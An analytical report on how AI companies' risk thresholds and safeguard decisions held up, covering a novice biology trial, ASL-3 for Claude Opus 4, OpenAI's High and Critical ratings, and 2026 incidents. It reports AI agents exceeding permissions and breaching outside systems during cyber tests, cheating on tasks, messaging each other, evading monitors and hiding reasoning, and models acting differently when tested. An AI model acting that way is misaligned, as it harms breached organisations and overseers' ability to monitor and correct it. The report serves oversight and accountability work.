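Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poorly worded questions. This weakens any claim that the trial rules out a risk from today's models. Better models could change the result a lot if much of the failure came from wrong answers, but would change little if much of it came from a lack of manual skill. However, the 2026 evidence is about the quality of the advice and doesn't show that a novice would follow it successfully.

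No one has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues could say only that future studies might find a larger effect. Active Site plans to repeat its trial.

The trial also gives no evidence about people who already have some training. In a written exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Written plans proved to be misleading evidence for novices, but trained people may be better at carrying them out. Thresholds about novices don't cover trained people, who start much closer to being able to do harm.

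METR (2026) published Righetti's own reflections on the trial. He thinks it showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. He also thinks such trials may understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may later build better tools around it. The trial's conditions could also lead it to overstate what a model makes possible, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and treated the tasks as separate exercises, whereas an attacker would have to arrange everything and join the steps together.

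He recommends a new trial about every six months. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Trials can therefore check whether companies interpret the quick tests correctly, but they are too slow to inform each release decision. Relying on periodic trials only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it offers little protection once a developer has published a model's weights. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is within the range Righetti gives for developing two of the leading biology question sets.

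The next trial would also have to be bigger or longer. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. No trial of realistic size could distinguish 7% from 6.6%. But these forecasts may be too low, as many earlier forecasts of AI test scores were.

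A larger trial could also compare models. All the models in the 2025 trial were near the frontier and participants could switch between them, so the results can't show whether people learn more from a model with higher scores. A new trial could give one group an older model, another a newer one with much higher scores, and a third the internet alone. If success in the laboratory rose with the scores, companies would have some reason to keep using the scores as a warning. If it didn't, a high score would be a poor reason to say that a model had crossed a threshold for helping novices.

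## When a threshold triggered safeguards, did the decision look right later?

Anthropic and OpenAI had already tightened their safeguards against biological misuse when the novice trial's results came out in 2026. Reviewers can use later evidence like this to judge whether a company needed to act. To do so, they sort past decisions by what the company did and what people have since learned about the model.

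| | The model had crossed the threshold | The model had not crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Company triggered safeguards | Needed | Unnecessary |
| Company did not | Missed | Rightly left alone |

Four decisions to trigger safeguards have a detailed public record, but it is much harder to tell whether each one was right. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026.

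### Two obstacles

If a company blocks dangerous requests and no attack follows, the filters may have stopped one, or nobody may have been trying. Even without safeguards, a year without an epidemic would hardly help a reviewer tell whether a model helps novices carry out biological attacks. On Righetti's estimates for lone attackers, the chance of such a year is 99.85% if no model helps novices and 99% if one does.

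Reviewers need evidence that isn't obscured by the safeguards. Researchers can test a model with its safeguards off, as they did in the novice trial. A company can examine the requests it blocked and count how many came from people with bad intentions. Reviewers can also look at what people did with similar models that had weaker protection, and at how easily testers got round the safeguards. If the safeguards were easy to defeat, they are less likely to be the reason no attack followed.

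The other obstacle is that a sound decision can turn out to have been unnecessary. If a company sensibly adopts cheap safeguards whenever a model has a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold, about seven in ten of those decisions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Reviewers therefore need to judge separately whether the decision was reasonable given what the company knew and whether the model had in fact crossed the threshold.

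### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but expected later models to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided, before it had finished testing its next, most advanced model, to give that model stronger safeguards even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start learning from its mistakes early.

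A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives some of the results. The two virology tasks allowed five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
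| Gain in the score of written weapons plans over the internet alone | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more significant | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Under 50% clears a model, over 80% suggests a crossing | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | As above | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virologists' test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |

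The results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task but did slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the weapons questions. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virologists' test, so that test could no longer distinguish between models. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, a consultancy, thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

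On written plans, Opus 4 gave a 2.53× gain, which was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's 2.8× line. The company judged the result too close to the line to rule out a crossing, and the trial was small enough to justify that caution. Each group had eight to ten people. Those with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. If the true averages were 38% and 50%, the gain would be only 1.3×. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3×. The trial is therefore consistent with a gain far below the lower line or well above the upper line.

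Sonnet 4 had not been cleared by every test either. It scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. The company kept it at ASL-2, mainly because it performed much worse than Opus 4 overall and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. That decision may well have been right, but it relied on judgement because the published thresholds alone did not settle it.

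When Anthropic explained the decision, it wrote that it had to adopt stronger safeguards if it had not yet shown that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. It also wrote that its policy allowed it to adopt them without being sure they were needed. Under the first description, Anthropic had to keep the safeguards until it could show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, whereas under the second it could drop them at any time. The policy then in force supports the stricter reading, because it let a model stay at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

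The company said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It did not say when it would decide or what result would lead it to that conclusion.

The safeguards burdened both Anthropic and its users. The company's filters added what it called a moderate amount of computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, although vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. At first the filters screened only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Its announcements don't quantify these burdens, so a reviewer can't check whether they were as modest as the company suggests.

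By September 2025 the safeguards covered only the Opus 4 family of models. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic defended the activation as a precaution and said it was waiting for a larger laboratory study. Its 2024 pilot with eight people found no sign that Claude helped, but the result was inconclusive because everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, including those with only the internet.

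In the larger study, the novice trial, people using Opus 4 and other models did no better on the core tasks overall. Anthropic had that result by February 2026, when it was still running the ASL-3 safeguards and trying to improve them.

The trial makes it more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it does not justify withdrawing the safeguards. Suppose reviewers had thought there was a 30% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and considered the trial's result three times as likely if it had not. Their estimate would fall to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3), or 12.5%. That is still well above the 2% needed to justify safeguards that impose a burden of 2 units to prevent a harm of 100.

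The activation was therefore reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May 2025, though on present evidence it was probably unnecessary as protection against novices. The company would add that practice with the safeguards was valuable in itself. That is plausible, since it has kept using them, but if the decision can be justified even when the model isn't dangerous, it is almost impossible to prove wrong.

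### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology at release, despite having no definitive evidence that it met the definition. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company argued that a series of seemingly minor gains can add up to crossing it. This answers the worry that a moving baseline hides a steady rise in risk, but it doesn't settle which small gain crosses the threshold.

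The agent's test results were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without the rating. The agent did no better than previous models on virology troubleshooting. It scored below the typical expert's 42% on questions about faulty laboratory instructions. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about OpenAI's evaluations, also notes that the agent performed much like o3.

SecureBio did find an improvement on tasks that depend on gathering information from many sources. On ten very hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison favors the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. SecureBio also noted that the agent was better than earlier models at identifying the most practical ways to cause harm, and this finding is harder to dismiss.

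Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would help graduate students and people with laboratory experience the most. Its mistakes could still set back someone with some experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The definition of the High level concerns help to novices, so this evidence supported a different concern. OpenAI had also planned for help to experts, and designed its safeguards to cover both groups.

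The safeguards made the model less useful to biologists with legitimate questions. A first filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model decided whether each answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of what the second model flagged was harmless, and it missed 16% of the dangerous material. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to catch more of that material. Both rates would be different in ordinary traffic. The company also relied on security controls to prevent theft of the model. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, the standard for these controls is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it.

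People who judged the decision at the time generally approved. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said publicly that he could not be sure the model would help a novice, but that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, held up the rating as an example for other developers. These opinions bear on whether the decision was reasonable, but they can't show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

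In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. In February 2026 it was still treating its newest model as High in biology, although that model and the others it was compared with scored below the typical expert on the questions about faulty instructions. GPT-5 was available to participants during part of the novice trial, and the result gave no sign that novices were getting the help OpenAI feared. The rating for ChatGPT agent was probably early by the definition. But the agent was so close to o3 that a reviewer who thinks the agent needed the safeguards should wonder whether o3 did too.

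### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gave more warning of its first High rating in cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said the model was below High but that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". GPT-5.3-Codex received the rating less than three months later.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company used three tests as early warnings: hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. Doing well on all three was necessary for a High rating but not enough to prove that a model deserved one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet the requirement on every test, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had crossed the High threshold.

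Most of the change came from the simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and scored 90% on the web applications, compared with 87% for the older model. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from eight. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the 12 may include scenarios that the model usually fails. OpenAI also warned that the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target.

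An outside laboratory, Irregular, got less striking results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long attacks under realistic constraints. On Irregular's other tests, it averaged 86% for network attacks, 72% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% for evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the two models ran with different supporting software, but it gives little support to the idea that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to cross the High threshold.

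OpenAI's messages about the decision conflicted. Its system card described it as a precaution, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the first model that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported. A reviewer who relied on the post would record that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

The safeguards meant identity checks for people who often used the riskier features and worse service for some others. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* says the company sends suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. On difficult examples, only 37% of the user messages and 24% of the model replies that OpenAI's monitor flagged were actually risky.

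The safeguards could also be bypassed. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for methods that would each defeat the monitor on every example, and found six. Britain's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. If attackers had been eager to use GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards would mostly have slowed them rather than stopped them. A quiet few months after its release would therefore be slightly stronger evidence that the danger was small. OpenAI argued that it could still detect and ban people who got through.

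Later evidence supports the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex as a sign of where models were heading. OpenAI put the same protections on GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and described it as its first general-purpose model to have them. GPT-5.5, which followed in April, could sometimes complete the simulated attack on a company network. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, its successors reached that level within weeks, so triggering the safeguards early had little downside for OpenAI and gave it time to fix the leaks.

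The rating did less to protect people from OpenAI's own use of its models. In February the company said readers might have misunderstood its framework. High cyber ability was meant to require safeguards for internal use only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of such independence. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which took place after the event, would not be adequate protection.

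In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model. OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week, according to Fortune (2026). The company has since tested its own safeguards and believes that those protecting the public version of the model would have prevented the incident. If this self-assessment is right, the High rating had led to useful protections, but OpenAI had not applied them during the test.

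### Astra

OpenAI moved from a precaution to a definite finding on Astra within weeks. Besides the browser and operating-system trials, it reported that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones. This is stronger evidence than the company had for either of its first High ratings.

It still falls short of the definition on a strict reading. The condition about working attacks requires many hardened systems and no human help, but OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system, and experts led the assessments. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation and may have had more evidence than it published, but outsiders can't confirm from those examples that the threshold was crossed. Either reading would probably have led to the same safeguards, since OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August.

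The safeguards for Astra were more burdensome than the others. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It delayed a large training run until 28 August and kept some smaller experiments on hold after that. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for a customer, which it says takes significant compute. A false alarm can stop a customer's task, even one unrelated to security.

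A reviewer can't attribute all of this to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the possible Critical rating as reasons for stricter training safeguards. OpenAI might have paused less if the breach hadn't happened, and it might have treated the breach as a problem with one test environment if there had been no threshold. Nobody recorded how much each contributed, so the effect of the Critical rating is already uncertain.

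OpenAI published one useful comparison. It took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the breach and added opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, pursued these opportunities in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This suggests that Astra is less likely to attack systems on its own initiative. The comparison doesn't show what a criminal could do with Astra, and OpenAI designed the test after the breach, knowing what had gone wrong.

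At the end of September 2026 OpenAI (2026) still listed Astra as Critical, but a month is too short to learn much about the decision. The safeguards may also make the decision harder to judge. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If the monitors report nothing, the model might be behaving well or the monitors might be missing something.

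### No trigger has been reversed

Neither company has reported withdrawing any of these safeguards, and both have extended them to newer models. The closest to a reversal was Anthropic's 2024 decision to demote its threshold for models that copy themselves, but no model had triggered safeguards under that threshold.

The triggers may all have been justified, but other explanations also fit this record. A company has little reason to decide that an old model was safe once it is selling a more capable one, because the newer model needs the safeguards anyway. Withdrawing the safeguards would also bring bad publicity if anything went wrong afterwards, and the company has already paid the main cost of building the filters. Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2, but it set no review date, so the safeguards stayed in place by default.

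Even a longer record without reversals would prove little. If reviewers examined ten triggers and judged none unnecessary, the 95% confidence upper limit on the true rate of unnecessary triggers would still be 26%, because at that rate the chance of finding none in ten is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5%. With four triggers the limit is 53%. Lowering it to 10% would take 29 triggers with none judged unnecessary, and lowering it to 5% would take 59.

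These figures assume, unrealistically, that the decisions are independent and that reviewers always recognise an unnecessary trigger. OpenAI's biology rating for GPT-5 largely repeated its rating for ChatGPT agent, so counting both adds little information. If reviewers would notice only half of the unnecessary triggers, finding none in ten decisions would be compatible with up to 52% of triggers being unnecessary. For most of the four decisions here, nobody has reached a firm verdict on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

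A record with no unnecessary triggers might be a bad sign. A company that adopts safeguards at a 30% chance of danger, because they impose little burden, should expect about seven in ten triggers to be unnecessary. If none were, the company would probably be waiting for much stronger evidence than it needs, or its reviewers would be reluctant to find fault.

### A decision log

Companies could learn more from these decisions if they recorded them in a form that others can review. Anthropic came close in May 2025 with a report on its new safeguards, in which Anthropic set out the threats, its plan and its assessment of whether the plan was sufficient. It later said that writing this had been useful and made regular risk reports part of its policy. A decision log would be shorter and would concentrate on the trigger. This is what an entry for Opus 4 could have looked like, with an invented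 probability, withdrawal rule and review date:

| Item | Entry for May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Threshold, in its exact wording | Significant help to people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons |
| Evidence | Plans improved 2.53×; virology tasks 83% and 72%; 17 of 33 weapons questions |
| Evidence still to come | Laboratory trial with novices |
| Chance that the model has crossed | 30%, the median of private estimates |
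| Cost of safeguards | Extra computing per request; share of harmless requests blocked |
| Result that would end the safeguards | A trial that rules out a doubling of novices' success |
| Review date | May 2026, or a month after the trial reports |

Everyone involved in the decision should write down their probability estimate before discussing it, and the log should keep any dissent. The company should give a copy to an auditor or regulator on the same day, because it could easily improve its stated reasons later. Some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish, but the auditor or regulator could hold the full version.

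The review date matters most when a precaution has become routine. On that date the company would have to publish whether the model had crossed the threshold, had not crossed it, or still couldn't be judged on the evidence. If the evidence didn't settle the question, the safeguards would stay on and the company would set a new date. For Opus 4, the novice trial would not have met the condition for withdrawing the safeguards, because it could not rule out a doubling. The company should finish the review even if it has replaced the model, since the result would show whether its tests and thresholds work.

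Two separate groups would review the decisions. One would see only the evidence available at the time, without the company's decision. Its members would also not be told what happened later, because people who know how events turned out tend to think they were easy to foresee. They would estimate the chance that the threshold had been crossed and say whether they would have adopted the safeguards. Their files should include decisions not to trigger safeguards, such as Anthropic's choice to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, so that they can't guess that every case ended in a trigger.

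The other group would judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. It would see the later evidence, including trials with the safeguards off, but not the company's original estimate. Because safeguards hide the harm a model could do without them, the company would also give the group a sample of blocked requests. Specialists would judge how many came from people trying to cause harm and how many from ordinary users.

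Once the log had enough entries, reviewers could compare the probabilities with the findings. If the company had given each of ten models a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold and three had, its estimates would look sound, even though seven triggers had been unnecessary. If none had crossed, the company would have reason to doubt its tests, because the chance of that would be less than 3% if its estimates were right. In the first case, the cost entries would show how much the seven unnecessary triggers had cost. Neither company can currently show this for any of its own triggers.

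## When no threshold was triggered, did that look right later?

When a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, it usually changes nothing, and outsiders may never learn of the decision. Some decisions do become public. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release. Anthropic has reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated research, and that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy.

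Findings like these usually accompany a release and cover only the dangers that the company's framework tracks. If a company keeps a model for its own use, or has no category for a danger, it may have no finding to publish. Some findings also depend on others. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 5 because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. If Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5, the error would carry over to Sonnet 5, but a reader would see two findings that seemed to support each other.

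### Three faults

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous biology task unaided, and a company sets its threshold at a model that doubles that share to 10%. One model raises the share to 8%, and the company correctly finds that it is below the threshold. If help on that scale later proves disastrous, the threshold was too high. Another model raises the share to 12%, but the company's trial measures only 8%. In that case the threshold may have been fine, but the company misclassified the model. A third model helps hackers, and the company never wrote a threshold for hacking.

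Each fault needs a different remedy, because better tests won't help if the threshold is too high, and lowering existing thresholds won't help if the company has none for the danger in question.

### An espionage campaign and no cyber threshold

Anthropic had no cyber threshold when a state-sponsored group used its models in a 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. People had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each operation.

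Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, listed cyber operations among the abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic was unsure where to set the threshold, and thought that such safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It planned to consult experts and test its models in the meantime.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic concluded that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. Testers had found the model unable to carry out mostly autonomous or advanced operations. No model had captured anything of value in five simulated networks, and Anthropic thought this inability made catastrophic harm much less likely.

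The campaign was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't contradict the company's main conclusion. It is harder to reconcile with the testers' finding. Anthropic says that AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign, and the attackers must have used an earlier model than Sonnet 4.5, which was not yet public. In the simulated networks, Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier models on almost every measure.

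Outside experts doubted that the AI had been so independent. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation "a hybrid model", with the AI working under human direction. If she is right, the testers may have been correct about the AI's autonomy, but the model was still useful to the attackers.

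Anthropic had partly anticipated this. It was watching for three dangers: unskilled attackers causing serious damage, a flood of smaller attacks, and help to the most advanced groups, including states. It noted that a model might help an advanced group while doing a smaller part of the attack. But the tests that reassured the company measured whether a model could complete an attack alone. They are better evidence of what an amateur could do with a model than of how much faster a state's hackers could work with one.

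A threshold might not have changed much, because experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether the model qualified. Anthropic's description of the worrying ability referred to "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". These attackers were stealing information, but one of Anthropic's examples was extensive, hard-to-detect intrusion into networks.

The response would also have had to fit the danger. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* notes that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were already under the ASL-3 standard. The filters required by that standard screened for help with biological and similar weapons. If the attackers used one of these models, the company's strictest safeguards were already active but designed for a different danger.

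Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. This is a reason to release the models, but it doesn't explain the lack of a threshold, because OpenAI has released models rated High, with safeguards and trusted access for defenders.

Anthropic eventually did something similar. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), by October 2026 its publicly available models had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work, and vetted professionals could apply for fuller access. It had dropped the cyber category from its policy in February and had not restored it by May. Without a threshold, a company can still add safeguards, but it can also remove them without breaking a commitment. The case counts against Anthropic's decision to wait for a better understanding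 of the danger before making any commitment. It is weaker evidence that a threshold would have stopped the campaign.

### Breaches during tests

In July 2026 the danger came from models that companies were testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the Hugging Face breach to agents running an internal research model and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* recounts that at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

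| Model | Cyber rating at the time | What the rating required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI's research model | None given in OpenAI's account | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three models | None, because the policy had no cyber category | Nothing |

Lowering OpenAI's High threshold would have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was already above it, and the research model was never meant for release, when most of the High safeguards apply. Critical is the only level at which OpenAI promises safeguards against a model's dangers during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

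A Critical rating for the research model might have prevented the breach, and there was some case for one. Its agents found and used several previously unknown flaws without human direction, and OpenAI later cited two such discoveries by Astra as part of its evidence for rating that model Critical. But the Critical definition concerns many hardened systems, and it is unclear whether those involved in the breach would count. The agents also pooled the work of many separate runs, which OpenAI thinks let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. OpenAI's wording refers to what "a model" can do and does not specify whether hundreds of cooperating copies count.

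Even a well-placed threshold would have been applied too late to make the tests safe. OpenAI was running them to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need on release, so it had reduced the safeguards before it knew the answer. A company has to choose the safeguards for a test based on a forecast of what the model might do.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This is a new capability threshold, although OpenAI defines it by comparison with an existing model rather than by the High and Critical levels. The rule is easy to apply to a model that is clearly stronger or weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to apply to one that is better at hacking and worse at everything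 else.

OpenAI replies that the main failures were the models' behaviour and the missing safeguards. The models had learned to cheat on tasks and rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

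The claim about the monitors is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learned from the investigation, so the improvements were designed with known behaviour in mind. The monitors it had in July might have missed more. But it was already running monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, so extending them to a risky test would probably have been a modest step.

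OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

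Outsiders have examined this period less closely than the breach itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the decisions of late May, when staff could have stopped the tests, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of them.

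Anthropic cited its own incidents as a reason for raising its risk estimate for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). If Anthropic had copied OpenAI's High threshold, its strongest models would probably have crossed it, since Mythos Preview outperformed a model that OpenAI had rated High. But most of the safeguards attached to that level concern release, so they might not have protected anyone from harm caused by a test.

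The July breaches are therefore evidence against frameworks that require little of a company before it releases a model. They are weaker evidence about where the High threshold should be, because moving it would not have changed the test environments.

### Persuasion after OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and left it to other company policies. The change also voided a forecast about whether a model would reach High in that category.

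In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If OpenAI had not dropped its persuasion category in April 2025, it would have had to decide whether such results amounted to a High rating, which would have required safeguards before release.

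This is the third fault, having no line, but OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its framework covers severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths, and winning a debate or raising a donation is far less serious. There is no agreed model of how a more persuasive AI system would cause harm on that scale, or of how much more persuasive it would have to be.

Persuasion does contribute to cybercrime, a danger OpenAI still tracks, because phishing works by persuading people. Low-skill crime of this kind accounted for almost three quarters of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity refers to automating attacks on defended targets and finding flaws that attackers can use. A model that was much better only at deceiving people might not meet either description.

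Anthropic also left persuasion out of its policy, for a different reason. In May 2025 it recognised the risk but thought the ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about. OpenAI had been rating models for persuasion until the previous month, so a rating was evidently possible, though perhaps not a good one. Either company could have kept measuring persuasion and publishing the results without attaching safeguards to them. Reviewers could then have tracked the ability and judged whether a threshold was overdue.

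The study is relevant to OpenAI's current revision of its framework, because each time a company rewrites its policy and leaves a danger out, it makes a new decision with newer evidence. The study doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in April 2025, because the results were not available then.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI based its decision on this behavior, and the model had crossed no new capability threshold.

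Newman and colleagues regard thresholds as one of the few things that might make a company decide against a release. This case shows that a company can also do that without a threshold. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face breach, when another incident would have been especially damaging, so this single case is weak evidence of what a company would do after a year without a serious incident.

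The case also shows a limit of capability thresholds. They measure what an agent can do, but the danger from an agent acting on its own also depends on how reliably it stays within its task. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was already rated Critical, so a higher rating would have added little to what OpenAI knew about the new model's abilities. OpenAI needed to know whether the new model would stay within its permissions.

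Results from one model may not carry over to the next. In the test that OpenAI built after the breach, the original Astra never took the opportunities to attack surrounding systems, but its successor was worse at staying within scope.

In its August account of the breach, OpenAI said it will slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. Shelving the model was consistent with that. But OpenAI hasn't published what result would have been good enough for release, so outsiders can't tell whether a later version has met the standard or OpenAI has relaxed it.

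A published limit on this kind of behaviour would be difficult to set. If a model never exceeds its permissions in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 breaches a day, some trivial and some possibly serious. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's own safety case.

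A rough limit could still be useful. If OpenAI had said beforehand that it would not release a model that exceeded its permissions in more than one test run in 1,000, it could not quietly accept one in 100 when a competitor released a better model.

### Cases chosen because something went wrong

These four cases are a poor guide to how often companies wrongly decide that a model has triggered no threshold. Two became known through breaches, one through a striking study and one through a newspaper report. Nobody has searched in a similar way for models that a company cleared and that then caused no trouble.

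Reviewing only the decisions that preceded an incident can overstate how often a company is wrong. Suppose a company has made 200 decisions not to trigger safeguards, and ten of them preceded an incident. Reviewers examine those ten and find four mistakes, or 40%. They then examine 38 of the other 190, chosen at random, and find two mistakes. Each decision in this sample represents five, so they estimate ten mistakes among the 190. Together with the four already found, that makes an estimated 14 mistakes out of 200, or 7%.

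The new estimate is still uncertain. Two mistakes in 38 could mean anywhere from two to about 31 among the 190, which would put the total between six and about 35. But the review would have found mistakes that had not yet caused an incident, which a review prompted by incidents would miss.

Reviewers also should not judge a decision only by its outcome. If safeguards are worth adopting only above a 2% chance of danger, as in the earlier example, a company is right to go without them for a model with a 1% chance. If it makes the same choice for 100 such models, it should expect one to turn out to be dangerous. A reviewer who saw only that model would blame the company for a sound policy.

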